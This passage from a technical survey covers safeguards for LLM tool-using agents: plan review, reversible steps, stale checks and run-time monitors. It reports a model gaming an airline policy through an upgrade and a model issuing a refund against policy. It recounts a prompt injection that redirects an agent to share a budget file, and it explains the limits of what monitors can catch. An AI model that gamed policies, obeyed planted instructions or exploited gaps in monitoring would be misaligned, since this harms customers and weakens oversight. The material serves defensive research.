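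SIEVE's advance graph settled fewer than half of the decisions. The second stage handled 3.60 actions per harmless task when the researchers sent it every monitored action, and 2.05 (57% as many) when they used the graph. Someone who reviewed only the graph would have missed most of the important decisions.

All 19 successful attacks exploited the weakness in the email task. The user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as an email, event or document, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to complete the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had replaced the action item with an instruction to give an outsider editing access to a budget file, and SIEVE approved the call. Liang and colleagues conclude that without an authenticated copy or other independent evidence,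 nothing in the run distinguishes the false instruction from a real one. But a limit set in advance on who may receive files could have stopped this attack even if no one recognised the instruction as false.

### Adding only supporting calls

Another approach lets the agent add preparatory steps while keeping the calls that deliver what the user asked for. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) calls these final calls terminal actions. A language model turns the user's messages into a list of requested results, each with its own terminal action. A classical planning program then finds the calls needed to supply the terminal actions' inputs. Because the values are still unknown, the program tracks only whether each input will have one.

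In their example, a user asks for Monday's weather in Paris and Nice and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The initial plan has five calls: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The planning program includes only one city lookup because it records that coordinates are available, but not which city they belong to. During the run, a language model detects that the coordinates for Nice are missing and adds a second city lookup. It later adds a date lookup for Tuesday, bringing the total to seven calls.

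Each addition may contain at most four calls. Every added call must help meet a condition of a later terminal action. The new calls, followed by the rest of the plan, must still work from the current state. An addition can't add, remove or reorder terminal actions. If a call fails or the plan stops working, the planning program searches again, and only this search can change the order of terminal actions.

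The three forecasts will therefore remain the only ones in the plan, however many lookups the agent adds. The rule also keeps the email's tasks out of the plan. The model that lists the terminal actions receives only the user's messages, so nothing written in the email can become a terminal action. The agent could read the email and report its contents, but the user would then have to request the tasks.

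Supporting calls can have side effects, though. In one of the benchmarks, an agent can send a message only if the phone's cellular service is on, so switching it on counts as support. Under a similar rule at the airline, an upgrade to business class could qualify as a supporting call if the developers listed business class as a condition for cancelling. GPT-5.4-mini used such an upgrade to get around the cancellation policy.

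Shrestha and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary agent that chooses one call at a time and with two systems, ReWOO and LLMCompiler, in which a language model plans first. All four used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for ToolSandbox, where it gives the average similarity to the expected milestones.

| Agent | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL | Retail |
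|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| ReWOO | 54.1 | 46.4 | 33.5 | 44.7 |
| LLMCompiler | 54.2 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

Having a language model plan first was barely better than choosing one call at a time, and LLMCompiler did much worse on three of the benchmarks. The full system did better on every benchmark, but part of its large lead on ToolSandbox depended on rules about the phone's settings that the researchers wrote by hand. When they replaced the planning program with a language model and kept everything else, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, the replacement made a clear difference only on ToolSandbox.

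The system checks whether a call concerned the right person or object only after the call has run. This is good enough when the agent requests a forecast for the wrong city, because it can request another, but it is too late to prevent a refund to the wrong customer. The researchers did not test the system against prompt injection.

### Whether the planned calls can run

A plan may look reasonable to a reviewer and still fail at the first tool call, for example because an identifier is wrong. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents get before a call fails. It defines the opening part of a run as executable if every call in it uses an available tool, has valid arguments, refers to values the agent already has, and meets the tool's conditions.

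They compared four agents on 564 tasks: 200 from BFCL, 200 from ToolSandbox, and 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ²-Bench. One was a ReAct agent. Another wrote a plan but didn't have to follow it. The other two used the plan to guide a ReAct agent, and in one of them a language model first checked the plan and could send it back for correction, with at most five versions. For runs with GPT-5.4, the table gives the percentage in which every call was executable, then the percentage that completed the task.

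| Agent | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Airline and retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69 / 61 | 74 / 59 | 95 / 43 |
| Plan written but not enforced | 78 / 78 | 82 / 61 | 94 / 46 |
| Unchecked plan guides the run | 47 / 94 | 48 / 69 | 93 / 51 |
| Checked plan guides the run | 94 / 94 | 94 / 63 | 93 / 46 |

On BFCL, the first call was executable in 95% of the ReAct agent's runs but only 77% of the runs guided by an unchecked plan. With Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, the figures were 89% and 53%. Checking the plan before the first action removed most of these failures. For GPT-5.4 on BFCL, the check raised the share of fully executable runs from 47% to 94%, although the success rate was 94% with or without it.

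The success rate stayed high without checking because the agents recovered from failed calls. GPT-5.4 with an unchecked plan completed 88% of the BFCL tasks in which a call had failed, while the ReAct agent completed none of the 61 where one of its calls failed. On ToolSandbox, the recovery rates were 73% and 27%. Del Rosario and colleagues argue that a ReAct agent can get stuck repeating a failed call, whereas an agent that can revise its plan sees the failure in the context of the whole task. These results fit that argument, but the agents failed on different tasks, and an unchecked plan may produce mistakes that are easier to fix. The agents that recovered well also still chose each call as they went, guided by a plan.

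On the airline and retail tasks, checking brought no clear benefit. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve. Llama-4 had more, but its share of fully executable runs was 60% with an unchecked plan and 51% with a checked one. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that what the customer says and changes in the data can make an early plan out of date. In a separate test on the same 164 tasks, they gave both agents the same initial plan and used GPT-5.4 as the checker. With checking, the share of executable runs rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 3.0), and each task used an average of 40,700 more tokens and took 177 more seconds.

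Early commitment therefore seems most useful when the request already determines most of the calls, as in many BFCL tasks. In a customer conversation, an early plan still gives the reviewer something definite to read, but the run may soon depart from it. If the agent decides later, the planner doesn't have to write dozens of fallback branches, but planning at every step can use many more tokens, as the CaMeL-NOVA study found with a version of Fides.

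A run can be executable and still do something wrong. For example, a call to cancel RES123 would count as executable because the airline's software would accept it without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown.

### Changing a plan after approval

If an agent tries to change a plan after a reviewer has approved it, someone or something has to decide whether the approval still applies. SIEVE leaves most of these decisions to a language model, whose input includes the history of the run and any text an attacker has planted there. When Liang and colleagues had another model rewrite the attacks using knowledge of SIEVE's scoring, the attacks' success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. The rise is small, but the model had only one attempt at rewriting each attack.

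A stricter rule would keep the approval only if the plan met two conditions. New calls must read data without changing anything or sending private information elsewhere, and every call with a side effect must keep its approved target, limits and conditions. The agent could replace the broken flown check with other lookups that establish the same fact, but it could not upgrade the cabin. Software can enforce most of this by comparing the two versions of the plan, if the tools are labeled accurately. Deciding whether the replacement lookups establish the same fact may still require a person or a proof.

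The software also has to recheck the rest of the plan, because an added call can undo something a later call needs. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a call that switches off a setting. The software should also compare each amended plan with the version the reviewer approved, since small changes can otherwise add up to a very different plan.

In the email task, almost every useful change adds a side effect, so under the stricter rule the agent must return to the user after reading the email. It can then present a definite plan, such as moving Thursday's meeting to Friday, sending the agenda to the team and paying the caterer $240. The user can review each step before any of them happens.

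## Reversible steps, commit points and checks that go stale

The office agent can stop and return to the user after reading the email because reading it changed nothing. It could also stop after moving a meeting if it could move the meeting back. The latest safe time for a review depends on which calls the agent can undo and for how long.

### What counts as undoing a call

Planning research has a definition to start from. As *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing risky tool calls, summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that held before it. Many calls fall short of this standard, but a second action can still offset them. They are compensable: the remedy makes up for the harm without restoring everything. An irreversible call has no adequate remedy. The airline agent can make calls of all three kinds:

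| Call | Kind | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a passenger's name | reversible | put the old name back with the same tool |
| Book a flight | compensable | cancel within 24 hours, though the refund takes five to seven business days |
| Refund a customer | irreversible | nothing, because none of its tools takes money back |

Cancelling RES123 is harder to classify. The agent has no tool that restores a cancelled reservation, so it would have to book the same flights again, perhaps at a higher price, and it couldn't do that if they had sold out. A cautious reviewer will treat a call as irreversible when its remedy depends on something the agent doesn't control. On that view, the commit point of this run (the first call whose side effect the agent can't undo) is the cancellation, not the refund.

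Whether a step is reversible also depends on who would undo it. The airline's finance department may be able to recover a mistaken refund even though the agent can't. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, notes that payments and messages often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own them.

Some calls that only read are irreversible too. Suppose an agent looks up a hotel by requesting a web address that contains the customer's passport number. The call may leave every database unchanged, but whoever runs the website now has the number, and no later call can take it back. The planning definition counts this call as irreversible only if the "state" includes what outsiders know. A reviewer who lets every read through until the first write would miss this disclosure, so only reads that send nothing private outside the company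 should go ahead without review.

A single call can also have several effects. Suppose the agent deletes a reservation record and the airline's software emails the customer. The agent can restore the record exactly, but the customer has read that they have no reservation and may already have bought another ticket. The reviewer has to classify the call by the effect that is hardest to undo, which here is the email. A correction sent within a minute would probably fix the problem, but one sent the next day might not. If the airline held outgoing emails for ten minutes, the whole deletion would be reversible during that time.

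### When a late check is enough

While the agent can still undo everything it has done, a reviewer who stops the run loses only time. The reviewer can therefore wait to see results that weren't available before the run.

This idea has roots in work on planners that act before they know everything. Genesereth and Nourbakhsh (1993), in *Time-Saving Tips for Problem-Solving with Incomplete Information*, gave rules for ignoring parts of the search for a plan. A planner can ignore one branch if another offers equal or greater information, provided that reaching the goal is the only measure of success and extra steps don't count against it. The rules are most useful to a planner that alternates between planning and acting, because it can use them to decide when to stop planning and act without overlooking an important alternative.

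More information doesn't help an agent that has already made its goal unreachable. Nourbakhsh and Genesereth (1996) addressed this danger in *Assumptive Planning and Execution*, for robots that fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. Their method must ensure that the robot never takes a step that makes the problem unsolvable, and never believes it has solved a problem when it hasn't. They used it on several real robots, including Dervish, which won a national robot competition in 1994. Golden and colleagues saw the same danger in software, where exploring can make a solvable goal unsolvable once an agent can run the UNIX command that deletes files.

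Keeping the goal reachable is a weaker condition than reversibility, because the robot doesn't have to be able to return to where it started. But an agent that handles other people's money needs more than a reachable goal. Its steps must be cheap to undo, the remedy must still be available when the reviewer decides, and nobody can have relied on the change in the meantime.

The cancellation of RES123 easily meets these conditions if the agent does all its lookups first, because they change nothing. By the commit point, the reviewer has only one of the 32 cases left to consider. In that case, the customer booked 12 hours ago and has not taken any of the flights, and the agent proposes to cancel RES123 and refund the price in the record.

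The reviewer still has to look ahead from the commit point to the end of the run. For example, they need to know what the agent will do if the cancellation goes through but the refund tool times out. This advance review covers only two calls and a few outcomes.

Declining a request can need review too, because the customer may not be able to ask again in time. Suppose a booking is 23 hours old and can be cancelled only because it is less than 24 hours old. If the agent wrongly declines, the customer loses the right to cancel an hour later. A review that looks only at write calls would miss this mistake, because declining doesn't involve one.

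### Acting in order to find out

Sometimes the agent can't do all its reading before it acts. In *On Planning while Learning*, Safra and Tennenholtz describe an agent that doesn't know which of two ways, E₁ or E₂, its environment works. The only action that leads to the goal under E₁ leads to a dead end under E₂. Suppose another action gives a different result in each case, and its effects can be reversed in both. The agent can take that action, see which case it is in, reverse the action, and then do what that case requires. Without a safe way to tell the cases apart, the agent may have no plan that is certain to work, even though each case has a solution on its own.

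The airline agent could face the same problem. Suppose a customer wants a flight only if the airline can carry their electric wheelchair, but the accessibility desk answers only when given a reservation number, so the agent has to book before it can find out. Booking corresponds to c and cancelling within 24 hours to d, although cancelling only compensates for the booking rather than fully undoing it, because the customer's money is tied up until the refund arrives.

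The reviewer must approve this booking without knowing the desk's answer. If the plan says what happens when the desk doesn't reply, they can still work out the worst result, which is that the customer goes without the fare for about a week. In this run, the booking becomes final once enough time passes, even if the agent makes no further call. An answer that comes after 30 hours is too late for the 24-hour rule, so the plan needs a guard such as "if there is no answer by hour 20, cancel".

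Plans that involve such experiments can still be easy to check. Safra and Tennenholtz consider problems where the number of possible environment behaviours and the number of states the agent can observe are both polynomial in the size of the problem's description. They prove that if such a problem has a plan that is certain to succeed, it also has one that is short enough to write down and that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding such a plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

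An early write can cause trouble later even if the agent can reverse it. *Planning for Contingencies*, which describes Cassandra, a planner that works out its branches in advance, warns that planners that look only as far as the next piece of information may miss interference between the actions before and after that point. If the trial booking uses $600 that the customer needs the same week for a relative's ticket, the second purchase will fail. Each step looked harmless when the agent chose it, but a reviewer with the whole plan could have noticed the conflict.

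### Holding changes back

Developers can also move the commit point later by stopping changes from taking effect until someone has reviewed them.

For files and databases, the agent can work on a copy. The reviewer compares the copy with the original and accepts or discards the differences. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a whole run in these terms, so that the run commits only if it satisfies the task's conditions and preserves facts that must always hold. Otherwise the system rolls back the run's intermediate effects or compensates for them. In a data analysis example, the agent explores data and changes its workspace, and the changes spread further only after it validates the result. But a developer can copy only what the company controls, which excludes the customer's bank and inbox.

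The agent can prepare a call to an outside system without sending it. *Cordon* (2026) records the local changes it can reverse and holds external effects in a staging area. It then checks the staged effects together with the agent's authority, the task's constraints and a record of which results led to which effects. Cordon releases the effects if everything passes, and can abort the run if not. Someone reviewing an email would see its actual text and recipient, which no plan written before the run could show. For RES123, the agent could stage the cancellation and the refund together, since the refund amount is already in the reservation record.

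However, a staged call returns no real result, so the agent can't learn anything from it. Staging the wheelchair booking would be useless, because the accessibility desk won't answer questions about a reservation that doesn't exist yet.

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. The cancellation tool might report which reservation it would cancel and how much the customer would get back. Somebody has to build this option into each tool, and it works less well for a series of calls, because each report starts from the present state of the records. Dry runs of two identical refunds could both show no problem, since neither has been paid when the tool reports. Similarly, the version of POLAR that its developers tested compares a proposed sequence of calls with the information it has about the current state, but doesn't simulate the complete state that would follow.

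Simulated tools go further and replace the outside world. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023), a language model stands in for the tools and makes up plausible results. Developers can see how an agent would behave with a banking tool before they build one, as long as nothing in the simulation connects to a real system. This helps them find recurring mistakes before deployment, but it can't show a reviewer what the real record for RES123 contains.

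### Compensating for what has already happened

If the agent can't hold a change back, it may be able to compensate for it afterwards. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this approach in *SAGAS* (1987) for databases, where a long transaction can hold resources that shorter ones need. A saga breaks the long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each with a compensating transaction Cᵢ. If the saga fails after Tₖ, the system amends the partial run by executing Cₖ, then Cₖ₋₁, and so on back to C₁.

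Sagas are faster because other transactions can run between the steps. But those transactions can also act on a half-finished state. If an agent cancels a reservation as one step of a saga, another customer can take the seat before the compensating step books it again.

In 2024, Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed GoEx, which lets a language-model agent act and the user undo the result. It limits the possible damage when an action can't be undone. Its designers thought that people would find it easier to judge what an action had done than to check the code beforehand. Acting first is reasonable when changing a file that nobody else has opened yet, but a refund would reach the customer before anyone judged it.

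Later systems differ in when they choose compensating actions. In POLAR's account, SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write them while it builds the workflow, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. A reviewer can read them along with the plan. STRATUS (2026) instead has an undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. It makes changes in limited batches and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or revert each batch.

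*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) breaks the job into finding the compensating tool for each call and finding that tool's inputs. The inputs may not exist before the run. To cancel the wheelchair booking, for example, the agent needs the reservation number that the booking tool will return. As with the refund amount, a reviewer can approve where the value comes from. If developers only prompt an agent to recover from errors, it has to infer both the tool and the inputs from the conversation and the tool descriptions. It does this after something has gone wrong, so nobody can review its choice beforehand.

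The agent also needs permission to compensate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy authorising an action under some condition should also authorise its compensation if the condition later becomes false. That makes sense when the remedy is about to expire, as with the 24-hour rule. But compensation is itself a side effect, so the reviewer should check it as carefully as the original call. The paper also notes that rolling back one agent's work may require coordination with other agents if their actions are interleaved.

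There is little evidence on how often rollback works. The survey *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works and found that only 27, or 6%, offered any way to roll back. It found none that measured the rollback of tools' side effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. If each compensation works 95% of the time and failures are independent, undoing all five of five calls works only 77% of the time. The survey also describes agents that restart after a crash and repeat their side effects instead of compensating for them, which could mean a second irreversible payment. Planning few writes before the review is therefore safer than relying on undoing many.

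### When the world changes after the check

Even at the commit point, a reviewer can rely on old information. Suppose the agent finds that RES123 is 12 hours old and asks for approval to cancel it, and the reviewer gets to the request 13 hours later. The booking is now 25 hours old, so its age no longer justifies the cancellation. The customer may also have boarded the first flight. Computer security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a system checks a condition but acts after the condition has changed.

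Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this flaw in language-model agents. They started from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and kept the 66 that required at least two tool calls and didn't involve prompt injection. They examined each task's correct sequence of calls by hand, looking for an early call that reads something and a later call that depends on it being unchanged, and found this pattern in 56 tasks. An agent could act on old information in those tasks, but the researchers did not stage attacks, so the result doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

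The researchers tried three countermeasures, using GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with such gaps reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools. For another countermeasure, GPT-4o labeled every ordered pair of tools as risky or not, and a monitor watched for the risky pairs. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans. It relied only on the tools' descriptions, while the researchers had also considered the request and the plan when judging which sequences were vulnerable.

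The remaining countermeasure merged two risky calls into one tool, so the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. With all three measures in place, the average gap fell 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans the researchers counted by hand. The combined test relied on the monitor for detection, so the monitor may have missed most of the vulnerable runs.

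Shortening the gap between calls helps little if a person has to approve the second one. Suppose a relevant record changes at random once an hour on average. The chance of a change is about 0.05% in 1.77 seconds and 0.002% in 0.08 seconds, but 15% in the ten minutes a reviewer might take. An attacker who can choose when the record changes has much better odds. Fusing the calls also removes the pause in which a reviewer could step in, so the fused tool has to enforce the guard itself by cancelling only if the flown check returns true.

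Written rules can also allow stale checks. The rule about flown flights that He and colleagues formalised requires a successful check before the cancellation but doesn't limit how long before, so a plan could check on Monday, cancel on Tuesday and still satisfy it.

One remedy is to give each fact an expiry time. The software agent that Golden and colleagues worked with attached expiry times to its beliefs, although they generally assumed that the world changes more slowly than their agent plans and acts. For RES123, the 24-hour ground lapses 12 hours after the check, so the finding about the booking's age has an exact expiry time. The result of the flown check doesn't, so the agent should repeat that check just before cancelling and return to the reviewer if the answer has changed.

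Repeating the check still leaves a short gap before the cancellation. The airline could close it by having the cancellation tool take a version number and cancel only if the record hasn't changed since the reviewer saw it. This would also help tie the approval to one exact transaction. The airline could instead lock the record during the review, but holding the lock until a busy employee answers would bring back the long waits that sagas were meant to avoid.

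An agent that works on other people's websites can't lock a page, so the page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on this kind of flaw and reports that one of them demonstrated it in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

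## Run-time monitors and what they can enforce

If a web page changes after the agent plans but before it clicks, reviewing the plan won't reveal the change. A run-time monitor, which checks each call as the agent makes it, has a better chance of catching the change. The monitor sits between the agent and its tools, compares each proposed call with a set of rules, and blocks any call that would break one.

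A monitor has access to actual results, which someone checking a plan does not, but only those from the current run up to the current call. When the agent proposes to cancel RES123, the monitor can't determine whether the refund will go through, or what the agent would have done if the booking had been 26 hours old.

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that this lack of information limits the rules a monitor can enforce. The result applies to monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break a rule, as firewalls do. Letting the program try a different step instead doesn't make more rules enforceable. The result doesn't cover theorem provers, such as the one in Soteria, because they examine the plan itself to learn about all its possible runs.

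### Safety and liveness

The result relies on the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which comes from earlier work by Lamport and by Alpern and Schneider. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

To make this exact, let σ be a run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any continuation. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks it,

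there is an i such that σ[..i]τ breaks the rule for every τ.

The violation has therefore occurred by step i, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. A rule is a liveness property if every finite run can be extended to one that satisfies it, so a monitor can never establish that a run has broken such a rule, however many steps it observes.

Schneider proves that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties:

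1. The monitor sees a single run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or breaks on its own.
2. The monitor can't see the future, and the run could end at any moment. It must therefore stop a run that breaks the rule so far, even if a later step would have put things right.
3. The monitor must intervene after a finite number of steps, so every violation has to show up in a finite part of the run.

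Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. A ban on leaking secrets fails the first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the agent would have sent a different message had the secret been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent has read a file, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

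There are even some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. "Reply to the customer within ten minutes" is a safety property, because once ten minutes pass without a reply, nothing later can undo the violation. A monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. It can enforce "reply within ten tool calls", because it can refuse any further calls if the agent hasn't replied by then.

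### A rule about the past and a rule about the future

A monitor can easily enforce the rule "Never refund before looking up the booking." It keeps a list of the bookings the agent has looked up and allows a refund only for a booking on the list. If the agent begins by proposing a refund for RES123, the list is empty and the monitor blocks the call. This is an access rule that depends on the run's history, a kind that Basin (2012) includes among those a monitor can enforce.

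The rule "after writing a file, read it back" is a liveness property. Suppose the agent has just written report.txt. It hasn't read the file yet but still could, so the monitor has no violation to act on. If the agent then stops, it has broken the rule, but the monitor has no further call to block.

The monitor could block every write, but then the agent could never do the task. It could instead block every call after the write except the read, but the agent could still stop without doing the read. Schneider illustrates the same problem with the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but can't make the seller provide it.

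The rule becomes enforceable if it reads "after writing a file, read it back before the task ends", and the agent has to announce that it is finishing. The monitor keeps a list of files the agent has written and not yet read back, and allows the agent to finish only when the list is empty:

| The agent proposes to | Files still to read back | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
| write report.txt | report.txt | allows it |
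| look up a colleague's address | report.txt | allows it |
| finish | report.txt | blocks it |
| read report.txt | none | allows it |
| finish | none | allows it |

A run that writes a file and finishes without reading it back now breaks the rule at a definite step, so the rule is a safety property. The monitor can block the finish, but it can't force the agent to read the file. If the agent crashes or reaches its turn limit first, the monitor can ensure that nobody counts the task as complete, although the unchecked file remains.

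The end of the task may also be too late a deadline. If the agent emails report.txt to a customer and reads it back afterwards, it finds any mistake only after the customer has the file. The rule's author can choose an earlier deadline, such as "before sending the file to anyone". A sensible deadline is the first later call that the agent can't undo.

### Monitors that add or hold back actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the program's sequence of actions. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that insert their own actions and suppress the program's without ending the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker model such monitors as edit automata and prove that these automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

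For report.txt, the monitor could insert the missing read when the agent tries to finish. The program around the agent would then have to give the result to the model or compare it with the intended text. Otherwise the monitor would satisfy the rule without the file being checked.

Suppression suits rules that require actions to happen together. Suppose the airline requires a refund with every permitted cancellation. The monitor can hold the cancellation until the agent proposes the refund, then release both. If the agent never proposes a refund, the cancellation never happens. This is similar to the staging in Cordon and has the same drawback, which is that the agent can't learn anything from a call that hasn't run.

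Inserting an action is riskier when the action has side effects. An extra read does little harm, but a monitor that issued missing refunds by itself would make payments that neither the agent nor the customer had requested. It would also need the right amount and recipient.

### Rules with a trigger

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which He and colleagues compared with Soteria, lets developers write short rules for an agent. Each rule names a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response. One of the paper's rules applies when an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the monitor asks the user to confirm.

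A rule's trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings, or the end of the task. The monitor can respond by stopping the agent, asking the user, having the model reconsider, or carrying out a predefined action. A developer could therefore write a rule that reads a file back when the agent tries to finish, inserting an action as edit automata can.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that runs Python code, giving it 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories. The agent refused many of them but tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. Excluding those categories raises the share to 91%, which fits the claim that AgentSpec intercepts over 90% of unsafe code. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 (17%) harmless and let them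 run.

In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules from a small set of examples, the rules caught 71% of the household hazards, and about 96% of their interventions were correct. This second result is a better guide to how rules perform on hazards that weren't used to write them.

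### Rules about order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for rules about the order of calls. Its rule language includes Before, which requires an earlier call, and After, which requires a later one. The read-back rule would be

After(write(file = f₁), True, read(file = f₂), f₁ = f₂).

Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record of the run. It then uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together, to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If no continuation would, Agent-C blocks the call. Writing report.txt passes this test because the agent could still read the file.

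This test can stop some mistakes earlier than a check of past calls would. Suppose one rule requires a refund after every cancellation, and another forbids refunding RES999, which is under investigation. A monitor that checks only past calls would allow the agent to cancel RES999, then would block the refund. Agent-C would block the cancellation, because no continuation can satisfy both rules. But it checks only what the rules permit, so it would accept a continuation that includes a refund even if the refund tool were down.

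When the model tries to end the conversation, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the run can end there. If the agent still has to read a file back, the run ends in a separate error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a safe ending satisfies the rules, so the proof doesn't cover runs that end in error. After-rules also can't mention the results of later calls, so they can require the agent to read report.txt but can't require the text to be correct.

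Agent-C can check the current records as well as the history of the run. One of its rules allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card, and the monitor looks up the original method itself instead of relying on the model. The guarantee assumes that no other process changes the records between the check and the action. If one can, the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw remains.

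When Agent-C blocks a call, the model tries again. If developers run an open model themselves, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call as the model writes it, but with a commercial model it has to request a whole new call. In a test with the small open model Qwen3-8B, regenerating only the faulty parts used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than starting the call over.

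Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each proposed call, on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The table gives results for the open model Qwen3-32B. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and the second is the percentage in which it also completed the task correctly.

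| Monitor | Retail | Airline | Seconds per task | GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 / 25.5 | 35.3 / 17.3 | 333 | 67.7 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 / 37.4 | 79.3 / 38.7 | 409 | 67.7 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 / 9.6 | 69.4 / 17.0 | 494 | 81.4 |
| Agent-C | 100 / 53.3 | 100 / 35.8 | 480 | 69.7 |

Agent-C's perfect policy scores, like Soteria's, follow largely from its design, so the completion figures are more informative. Both rule monitors helped the agent finish more tasks, probably because a blocked call made it do the step it had skipped. AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C, so the stronger guarantee didn't always lead to more completed tasks.

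Stronger models gained less from Agent-C. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of correctly completed tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% in airline. In another 17 retail tasks, written for the study, the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Claude did what the customer wanted in 29% of these tasks without a monitor and in none with Agent-C. In one run without a monitor, it tried to send a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card.

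Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec's own checks take milliseconds, so most of the extra 76 seconds per task in the table probably came from the agent retrying blocked calls and working longer.

### Forecasting a violation

A monitor that waits until a call breaks a rule may intervene too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot breaks no rule when it goes to fetch a parcel, but the risk grows while it is away.

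ProbGuard estimates this risk from earlier runs. Developers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system counts how often the agent went from one state to another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%.

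These probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses this chain to calculate P, the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If P falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to the model's prompt. For example, if P is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, the model might receive a warning that it is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

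The same method works for deadlines. When an obligation begins, ProbGuard starts a countdown, and the run enters a violation state if the countdown reaches zero. "Respond within ten seconds" then becomes "never reach the violation state". The monitor still can't pause the countdown, but an early warning may give the agent time to respond.

ProbGuard's designers tested it on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

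| Response when P is too low | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented almost all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning the model instead preserved much more of the work but allowed more than five times as many unsafe runs. A warning may be enough when a mistake would break a plate, but it is a weak safeguard before an irreversible payment.

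The researchers measured false alarms on a self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, no safe scenario set off an alarm, but 75% did at 0.5 and all did at 0.7. The 0.7 threshold also gave the longest warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision. At 0.3, the seven average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds, and three were under one second.

With the probabilities calculated in advance, checking each of the household agent's decisions takes under 50 milliseconds. Checking each of the car's takes about 100. Collecting enough earlier runs is harder. The researchers used 30 per task, while a formal bound on the error in the household model would require between 530 and about 100,000. Even a well-estimated P describes only how similar runs tend to go, so it can't be used to determine whether this customer is entitled to cancel RES123.

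### A second model as judge

When a policy is hard to write as a formula, a monitor can give it to a second model in ordinary language and ask whether each proposed call complies. The second model could judge whether a customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling, which neither the Soteria rules nor a simple trigger can determine.

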